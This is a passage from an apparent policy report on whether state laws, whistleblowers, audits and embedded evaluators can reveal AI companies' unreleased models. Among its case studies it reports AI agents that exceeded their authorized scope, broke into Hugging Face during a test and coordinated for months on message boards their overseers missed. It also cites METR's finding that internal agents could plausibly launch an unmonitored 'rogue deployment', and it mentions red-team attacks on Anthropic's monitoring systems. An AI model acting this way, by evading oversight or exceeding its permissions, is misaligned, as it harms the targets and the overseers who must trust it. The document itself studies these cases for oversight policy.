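for one false summary. In Europe, where a misleading reply to the Commission could cost it up to €600 million, the same chance of discovery would make the expected fine as much as €30 million. A higher fine therefore makes a difference, but the chance of discovery matters just as much, and it is low as long as the company keeps the evidence.

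That evidence includes test results, records of chip use and logs of what the model did. The Attorney General could demand it in a lawsuit but would first need a reason to sue. SB 53's five-year retention rule applies only to material that companies redact from publications, so it does not require Larkfield to keep the assessment that a confidential summary is based on. Larkfield could send the summary in March and delete the test results in April without breaking that rule.

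Lawsuits are also more likely after something goes wrong in public. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported in November 2026 that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. The state has no such incident to act on when a company hides a lead in AI that has harmed nobody.

The ban on false statements should still discourage outright lies. It is risky for Larkfield to deny in writing that a model exists if 500 people there use it every day. Charnock and colleagues add that disclosures create a record outsiders can use to judge later claims. Suppose Larkfield tells California in June that it has no internal model stronger than its public one. In November it releases a new model and mentions that researchers had relied on it since April. An official who compared the two documents would have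 good grounds to investigate, though by then the lead would no longer be hidden.

The ban does little about vague statements. Kwon and Casper suggest stronger penalties, including fines that rise with revenue, a halt on new releases until a company complies internally, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent a model. But they acknowledge that the state can punish only violations it discovers, so they consider whistleblower protection essential.

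### Whistleblowers

An employee can reveal a model that officials did not know to ask about. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to deal with the problem. The list does not include journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the internal-use summaries.

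SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of Larkfield's risk team would qualify, but the engineer who invented its data-selection method probably would not. She could still report a violation of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law, because SB 53 preserves that right.

The larger gap for hidden leads is in what employees may report. SB 53 would not protect an employee who told the government about an extraordinary but harmless model for strategic reasons, because such a model is neither a catastrophic risk nor a violation. But if Larkfield had described the model falsely in its summary to California, she could report the false statement and would probably have to explain what the model could really do.

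The whistleblower rules cover more models than the reporting rules. They apply to dangers from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If Larkfield had trained one very large model and then used its secret method to make an equally dangerous one with half the threshold's compute, it would not have to send California a summary of the second model, but a member of its risk team could still report the danger.

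In a retaliation suit under SB 53, once an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors each quarter. Kwon and Casper find no equivalent protection in New York's law.

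Even strong whistleblower protection works only if someone sees the problem, realizes that a regulator would care, and accepts the risk to their career. If a company limited a secret model to twenty trusted researchers, there might be no such person.

### Independent audits

An auditor can look for problems without waiting for an employee to come forward. California has twice considered requiring audits. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required outside audits of the largest developers (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). An early version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement to address opposition, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

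Illinois will therefore be the first of the three states to require audits, starting in 2028. The audits will cover the internal-use summary, so an auditor could compare what Larkfield told the state with the assessment it carried out. This would expose a summary that left out the worst findings, but not a lead that Larkfield had never had to assess.

California has passed two laws that could support audits. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes Senate Bill 813 as a framework for independent verification organizations, which assess AI models for safety and risk. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. In September, Newsom ordered agencies to recommend how California could make independent verification mandatory, which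 suggests that the two laws regulate auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire them.

An audit could find a hidden model if the auditor could see complete records of a company's computing. Suppose Larkfield had 50,000 chips running for 90 days, a total of 4.5 million chip-days. Its documents account for 1 million chip-days of training and 2 million for serving customers and running ordinary experiments. The other 1.5 million remain unexplained. If each chip performs 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, the missing time amounts to

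1.5 × 10⁶ × 3.5 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 5.3 × 10²⁵

operations, more than Larkfield needed for its known model. Idle machines or failed runs might explain the difference, but an auditor would know to ask. Unlike Kwon and Casper's regulator, the auditor wouldn't need to suspect in advance that a particular model existed. The calculation only works if the records cover every chip, including those Larkfield rents, so an audit limited to documents that Larkfield selected would miss the model.

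Auditors also need to be independent of the companies they examine. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. An auditor who kept asking a company about 1.5 million chip-days might not get another contract.

### Evaluators inside companies

An evaluator who works inside a company could see a new model within days of its first use, whereas an annual audit might come eleven months later. In September 2026, the news agency ANI reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed the company to accepting embedded outside evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. In an order that month, Newsom asked agencies how California could require external safety evaluators at AI companies.

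Charnock and colleagues describe a smaller exercise in which David Rein, a METR staff member, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents. He found several new vulnerabilities. An official with only a written description of those systems, rather than close access to them, would probably have missed these vulnerabilities.

Embedded evaluators help a government only if they can tell officials what they see. Suppose Larkfield's evaluator notices that a new model is doing most of the researchers' work. If her contract forbids her to discuss it outside the company, someone independent will have verified Larkfield's lead, but officials will still know nothing about it.

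The broadest outside examination of internal models so far is METR's first Frontier Risk Report. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and specific unpublished information, including how they used the models internally. METR studied what the models could do, whether their behavior matched their developers' intentions, and how well the companies monitored them. METR calls the result the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date.

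METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment," meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. It did not claim that any agents had done so. Such a deployment could make a company's reports inaccurate, because the company can't report activity it doesn't know about.

For finding hidden leads, METR's method matters more than this conclusion. METR had access to the best internal models of four competitors in the same period, which no official could get through the California or EU filings. With that access, an assessor could give the models the same tests and compare how much research each one did. But METR designed the exercise to assess catastrophic risk, and its main finding concerns AI companies generally, so the exercise doesn't show which company was ahead.

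The exercise also left out many developers, including xAI and every Chinese company. Participation was voluntary, and a company with an exceptional secret would have had the most to lose by taking part. The results aged quickly, since Anthropic had trained three more models by October. Anthropic also redacted parts of the later assessment, so the public could not see everything METR saw.

In the White House accord of September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) agreed on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Unlike METR's exercise, the accord includes xAI. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so the government would have no legal remedy if Larkfield signed it and then hired an auditor who looked only at published models.

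The table compares the ways of checking a company's statements, including the government testing described earlier.

| Means | Who selects the evidence | When officials might learn of a hidden model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for false statements | The company, until a lawsuit | After someone notices a contradiction | Little effect on vague reports |
| Whistleblower | The employee | At any time | Narrow protection and few people who know |
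| Annual audit | The auditor, within the access granted | Up to a year after the model's first use | Pressure to please the company |
| Embedded evaluator | The evaluator, within the access granted | Within days, if the contract allows it | No general legal duty to admit one |
| Government testing | Officials choose the tests, and the company supplies the model | Once the company offers the model | No list of models held back |

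### Proposals of November 2026

Two reports from November 2026 propose stronger checks. In their Carnegie study, published on November 10, Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in bad policies, while those that wait may leave society exposed to serious harm. In their view, SB 53 eases the dilemma by generating evidence that government bodies can verify.

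Kwon and Casper, by contrast, find no mechanism in SB 53 for checking whether a company's summary matches what happens inside it. Americans for Responsible Innovation agrees. The law's text supports these critics, because it lets officials receive reports, review some of them and sue, but gives them no power to inspect models or records. Singer and colleagues seem to accept that much remains to be built. They recommend that California strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

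Their study also illustrates how few people have the necessary expertise. Besides the writer who moved to California's emergency office, another has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser has gone to OpenAI. When companies, regulators and the people who study them all come from the same small group, it is hard to find competent, independent checkers.

On November 18 Newsom released a more detailed set of recommendations, which the Government Operations Agency had prepared with four outside experts and the emergency office. They are proposals, and California's lawmakers would have to turn them into law. Several would directly affect hidden leads:

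- Independent testers would examine models through all stages of training, development and deployment, so a model would not escape because its developer never released it.
- Developers would disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development.
- The state would license auditors and could assign them to companies, so that companies would no longer hire their own.
- Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.
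- Developers would report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and more kinds of incident would count.

UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency, adds that the testers would have sufficient access to models and give state regulators their unredacted findings. Larkfield could then keep its data-selection method from the public, while officials could check the company's reports against what an independent tester had found out about the method.

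Disclosing the computing used for automation would fill a gap in all three state laws. Officials could see whether Larkfield was relying more on AI for its research, even if its models were no more dangerous than before. But companies would have to count this computing in the same way. If Larkfield excluded experiments that an engineer had approved with one click, and Northgate included them, Northgate would appear more automated even if the two worked identically.

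The plan would also let the state limit the use of AI to develop AI. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin says this could mean a cap on the computing power a company devotes to automated AI research. To enforce a cap, the state would need independent measurements of the company's total computing power and the amount used for this research. Even a very high cap would therefore give California a reason to collect figures it doesn't receive today.

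Wiblin supports the plan and considers it much stronger than anything he has seen another government propose. He thinks companies could not avoid it by leaving California, since they can't move all their researchers within a few months. He expects opponents may challenge it in court. Newsom is about to leave office, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through, and lawmakers could introduce bills from December 7.

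## How governments learned of unreleased models in 2025 and 2026

In the best-documented cases of 2025 and 2026, outsiders learned of an unreleased model from its developer, a leak, an accident or the press. No public account credits a legally required report. The cases also differ in how much outsiders learned. An official may know that a model exists but not what it can do, or know what it can do but not how the company made it.

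### Mythos Preview and Washington

The most complete record is of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Early results during training suggested that the model would be very capable, according to Anthropic's public report on it, the *System Card* (2026). Anthropic worried that the model might damage the company's own systems, so for the first time it held a 24-hour review of a model's behavior before allowing wide internal use. Staff received an early version on February 24, 2026.

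The public learned of the model by accident 30 days later. In *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, Nolan (2026) reported on March 26 that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could search them. One was a draft announcement that named the model and described it as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities." Anthropic blamed human error and confirmed that some customers were already testing the model. It officially announced the model on April 7.

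The date the US government learned of the model is harder to establish. On April 10, Fortune (2026) wrote, citing Axios, that Anthropic had warned officials at least a month earlier, which would mean by about March 10, two weeks after internal use began. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), published on March 29, reported that Anthropic "is privately warning top government officials" about the model, without giving a starting date. Officials therefore knew no later than March 29, three days after the leak.

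Anthropic's own statement also leaves unclear whether the briefings came before the leak. According to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*, the company had briefed senior officials on the model's full capabilities before "any external release." The briefings came before the leak if Anthropic counted early customers' access as an external release, but they could have come after it if the company meant the April launch. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark later confirmed on the record that the Trump administration had been briefed and said the government "has to know about this stuff," according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026).

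An Anthropic official told Axios that the company had briefed the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect banks, power plants and other essential services. The official would not say whether it had also briefed the Pentagon, with which it was in a bitter dispute (Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026)). Defense One (2026) adds that CAISI, the American safety institute, was among the bodies briefed.

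An agency could be briefed on a model without having access to it. On April 16 the White House and Anthropic were still discussing the federal government's use of Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Three days later Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using the model, although the agency is part of the Defense Department, whose leaders were calling Anthropic a "supply chain risk." A second Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported on April 21 that CISA still had no access. Each *Scoop* relies on two unnamed sources. If both are right, the NSA could examine the model itself, while CISA, the country's main civilian cyber defense agency, had to rely on Anthropic's description.

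### British and European access

Britain got the model early, but the exact date has not been published. Anthropic's system card lists "government organizations" among the outside testers but doesn't name them. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg story, describes Britain's AISI as among the first testers outside the United States. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* dates AISI's published evaluation to April. AISI may well have had the model before the announcement, but these accounts don't prove it.

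Tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI) gave officials knowledge that a briefing could not. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all attempts. The next-best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

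The comparison with Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy, gave Britain a rough measure of the gap between public and unreleased models in this field. With only 10 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly lie between about 11 and 60 percent. The simulated network also had no defenders. The model's results were still improving when AISI reached its computing limit, so the test may have underestimated what an attacker with a larger computing budget could do.

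The European Union waited much longer. By May the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic but still had no access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, avoided saying whether the Commission had asked for it. OpenAI offered its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, without being asked.

In late May Anthropic proposed giving ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos, and the two sides argued for months about the terms. Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*, citing CNBC, reported that Anthropic had told the Commission it needed US government permission to share the model. The headline was premature, since Regnier had welcomed only "potential future access." The American restrictions on foreign access in June complicated the talks further.

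ENISA did not receive a Mythos model until September, when it got Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to selected partners three months earlier. The Commission confirmed the access on September 10, 156 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, by then the newest version, and AISI did not get that version before it launched.

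Before the EU had access to Mythos, three individuals reportedly gained unauthorized access, apparently through a vendor's systems. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a California state bulletin, cited these reports on April 28. Anthropic said it had revoked the access.

### What the law required for Mythos

California's SB 53 was in force throughout. It probably required Anthropic to publish a transparency report by April 7, when the company gave outsiders access to the model, but the public learned of the model from that day's announcement, if not from the leak. The confidential summary of internal-use risks could in principle have reached the state sooner. The chance that a quarterly filing fell within the 30 days before the leak is 30/91, about 33 percent, and even a filing in that window might not have identified the model.

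The April 28 bulletin shows some of what California officials knew, or at least what they could repeat. Cal-CSIC, the state's cybersecurity center, is part of the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the SB 53 summaries. The bulletin draws only on public sources, including Anthropic's system card, security companies and Reuters, and it gives the release date as April 14, a week after the actual date.

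The state may have had better information than the bulletin shows. SB 53 restricts the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, so the staff who wrote the bulletin may not have been allowed to see them. Even if they had been, they could hardly have put a confidential filing into a public document. The wrong date suggests carelessness with public facts more than it indicates what the state knew confidentially.

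If Anthropic intended to put the model on the EU market, it owed the European Commission a notice of the training run, possibly months before the leak. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. If Anthropic sent no notice, it could argue from this that none was required, though supplying the model to even a few European customers could count as placing it on the market.

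Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* concludes that governments had to rely on the company's goodwill. In April, the Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's model rules, and New York's law was not in force. The article is right about enforcement, but it overstates the state laws when it claims they require disclosure of frontier models' capabilities. SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments, not test scores.

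The article's main remedy would let officials test a model and pause its release, but only when the developer wanted to make it broadly available. Under that rule, Anthropic could still have used Mythos internally from February without telling anyone. The article's other suggestion, licensing training runs above a set amount of compute, would have revealed the model earlier if the run was large enough.

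### The part of Mythos that stayed secret

By mid-April, anyone could read hundreds of pages about what Mythos Preview could do, but they still could not learn what had made it so much better. In the system card, Anthropic combined many benchmark results into one index and found that its models had improved between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos as before, depending on which earlier model it used as the breakpoint.

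Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to advances by human researchers. It based this on interviews with the people involved, who said they had made the advances without much help from the AI models of the time. The company called this its most direct evidence, and also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly," because the details were sensitive.

A reader therefore knows that at least one unpublished technique contributed to the jump, but has only Anthropic's word for who found it. External reviewers received more detail. METR and Epoch AI both tested the model before release, but Anthropic did not specify in that passage which reviewers learned about the advance, or how much they learned. No public account mentions a government agency receiving the same information. That arrangement would appeal to Larkfield, because it could brief officials thoroughly about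 a model's dangers and let them run it for a month without ever mentioning the data-selection method behind it.

### OpenAI's mathematics models

On July 19, 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Delaney and Acharya noted that OpenAI held this model back when it launched GPT-5 a few weeks later. OpenAI did not say publicly when its staff had started using or testing it.

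As far as the public record shows, governments learned of the result when everyone else did. No law required OpenAI to tell them sooner. Trump had revoked the federal reporting order in January, the EU's model rules did not apply until August 2, and California had not yet passed SB 53. OpenAI probably announced the model because the result was impressive. Few people would have heard of the model if it had scored badly or if OpenAI had been training it to do something less suited to publicity.

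The second case began in September 2026, when OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. On October 6 it released 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model behind that claim in a post called *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI acknowledged that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

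Lean gives outsiders an unusual way to check a hidden model's ability. If the proof passes Lean's checker, it is valid, so an official can verify it without trusting OpenAI or using the model. Someone still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the mathematical claim, which takes expertise but no access to OpenAI.

The proofs don't show how good the model is on average. If it produced 700 correct results, it could have attempted 1,000 problems and solved 70 percent of them, or attempted 70,000 and solved 1 percent. The proofs also don't show how much computing they took or how much mathematicians guided the work, and they reveal almost nothing about how OpenAI trained the model.

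More laws were in force by the time of the manuscripts. A summary to California or a notice to the European Commission could have revealed before September that a large new model existed, but not that it could settle open problems in mathematics. The public learned far more about that ability from OpenAI's publicity than any regulator could have demanded in a routine filing.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

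OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between July 11 and 13, 2026, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on July 16, four days before OpenAI determined that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

OpenAI later admitted its role publicly, and Commission officials said the company had informed them first. On August 26, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports on the incident. METR counted about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which had joined the attack. Bloomberg's later summary in Business Standard adds that agents had been coordinating on undetected message boards for months beforehand. So the coordination went unnoticed outside the company, and apparently inside it, for much longer than the three-day attack.

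It is unclear whether the law required a report. Under SB 53, a harmless break-in is reportable only if the model deceived its developer. Undetected message boards might suggest deception, but the agents could also have used a board that nobody had thought to check. If OpenAI discovered a reportable incident on July 20, its 15-day deadline was August 4. The longest ordinary deadline in the EU Code of Practice would have fallen on the same day, if the Code covered models still being tested. Any report to California would be confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

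The incident revealed more about what the agents did than about any lead OpenAI held. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* describes the source only as "one of its frontier AI models." Anthropic's parallel disclosure on July 30 was more informative on this point. Anadolu Agency reported that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organizations during tests dating back to April. The public probably would not have heard about the internal model in July if nothing had gone wrong.

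According to Engadget, the change to SB 53 that OpenAI proposed in August covers only serious incidents in which a model could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. The change would help officials learn about future break-ins, but not about a model that caused no such incident, however advanced it was.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

The public learned of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's public release, planned for October. According to the story, as relayed by Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope during internal tests. OpenAI has not published the tests' start date.

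Cancelling the release also meant that OpenAI didn't have to file California's transparency report or the EU's Model Report, since both are tied to release. Yet OpenAI cancelled because of a safety problem, which is what a risk report is supposed to describe. A company that is more worried about a model is therefore less likely to publish the report that would explain its concerns.

Other disclosure duties could still apply. If OpenAI assessed the catastrophic risks of using GPT-6.1 internally, California should receive a summary on the normal schedule. If OpenAI planned to sell the model in Europe, the Commission should have received notice of the training run long before September, and it could now demand more information. American officials may also have known about the model. OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra under the voluntary review created by the June 2026 executive order, and if GPT-6.1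 was due for release in October, officials could have begun examining it in September. There is no public information on whether any of these conditions were met or whether any government was told about GPT-6.1.

The press report gave outsiders the model's name, a planned release date and one troubling result, but not enough detail to judge how serious the result was. A model that exceeds its authority might do so in 1 percent of tests or 40 percent, and it might read a file it shouldn't or attack another company. An official would need the test records to tell the difference.

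### The channels compared

| Case | Internal use or testing began | When outsiders learned | Who learned first, and how | Legal duty at the time | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 | US officials by March 29, perhaps by about March 10; the public on March 26 | US officials or early customers, from Anthropic; the public, from a leak | California: periodic summary, and probably a public report by April 7. EU: notice if Anthropic planned to market it there | Existence and detailed capabilities |
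| OpenAI's olympiad model | Not published | July 19, 2025 | The public, from OpenAI's announcement | None | Existence and one skill |
| Model behind the 722 manuscripts | Not published | September 2026 | The public, from OpenAI's claim about Navier–Stokes | California: summary of any risk assessment. EU: notice under the same condition as for Mythos | Existence and many results |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Months before the attack of July 2026 | Attack on July 16; OpenAI's role after July 20 | Hugging Face, as the victim; the Commission heard from OpenAI before OpenAI went public | Possibly an incident report by August 4 | Behavior in detail, little about the underlying model |
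| GPT-6.1 Astra | Not published | September 28, 2026 | The public, from the press | California: summary of any risk assessment. EU: notice under the same condition as for Mythos | Existence and one safety problem |

The last two columns show little relation to each other. Publicity depended mostly on whether someone had a motive to talk. The olympiad model became famous although no legal duty applied to it, while the public knows hardly anything about GPT-6.1 Astra, to which several duties may have applied.

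Private briefings gave officials a modest head start at best. If Fortune's date is right, US officials heard about Mythos roughly 16 days before the leak. If the warnings began only in late March, they may have had no head start at all. Access to the model was more useful than early notice because AISI and the NSA could find out for themselves what it could do. The EU had stronger legal powers than the US or the UK but waited longer than either to run a Mythos model.

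Incidents and press reports can reveal a model without the developer's consent, so they are useful when a developer wants to hide one. But officials can't rely on them. The public knows about two of these cases only because the agents interfered with Hugging Face and sources talked to the Wall Street Journal.

The public did not learn through any of these channels how a company had made its model, so none of the five cases is an example of a disclosure rule exposing unpublished techniques. Anthropic came closest by admitting that a research advance existed and giving reviewers some details. The other cases lack even that much disclosure.

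### Cases missing from the record

The table shows how the public learned, and it is much weaker evidence about governments. California must keep internal-use summaries confidential, the American review under the executive order publishes no results, and an intelligence agency that learned of a model by its own means would not announce it. If officials stay silent about a filing they have received, and also have nothing to announce when they have received none, then

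P(silence | filing) ≈ P(silence | no filing)

and the silence is no reason to change one's mind either way. There is some evidence that governments do know more than they publish, since NIST's count of evaluations includes models that outsiders cannot name.

The table also omits models that nobody outside the company has discovered, and these probably differ from the ones it lists. Suppose companies kept back 20 strong models over two years. Ten belonged to companies that talk openly about their work, which announced eight of them. The other ten belonged to secretive companies, which announced none, though one leaked. The companies therefore disclosed 40 percent of their hidden models voluntarily. An observer who knew of only the nine models that were announced or leaked, and not the other 11, might conclude that the rate was 89 percent.

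The published cases also skew toward abilities that alarm people, such as finding thousands of software flaws, or that make good publicity, such as proving theorems. A cheaper training method could give Larkfield a larger advantage than any of the five models gave its owner without leading to an incident, a leak or an announcement.

Disclosure delays are likely to look shorter than they are, because companies have not yet revealed the models they hide for a long time. Suppose two hypothetical companies, Larkfield and Northgate, each start using one new model at the beginning of every month from January. Larkfield reveals each model after two months, and Northgate after twelve. At the end of December, an observer would know of ten models from Larkfield and none from Northgate. The average delay would seem to be two months, although across both companies it is seven.

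At least one unreleased model, an Anthropic model from 2022, took about four years to appear in a public account of this kind, METR's October 2026 assessment. A list of hidden models compiled in 2023 from public announcements could easily have omitted it, and a similar list for 2026 may have gaps that nobody can fill until 2030.
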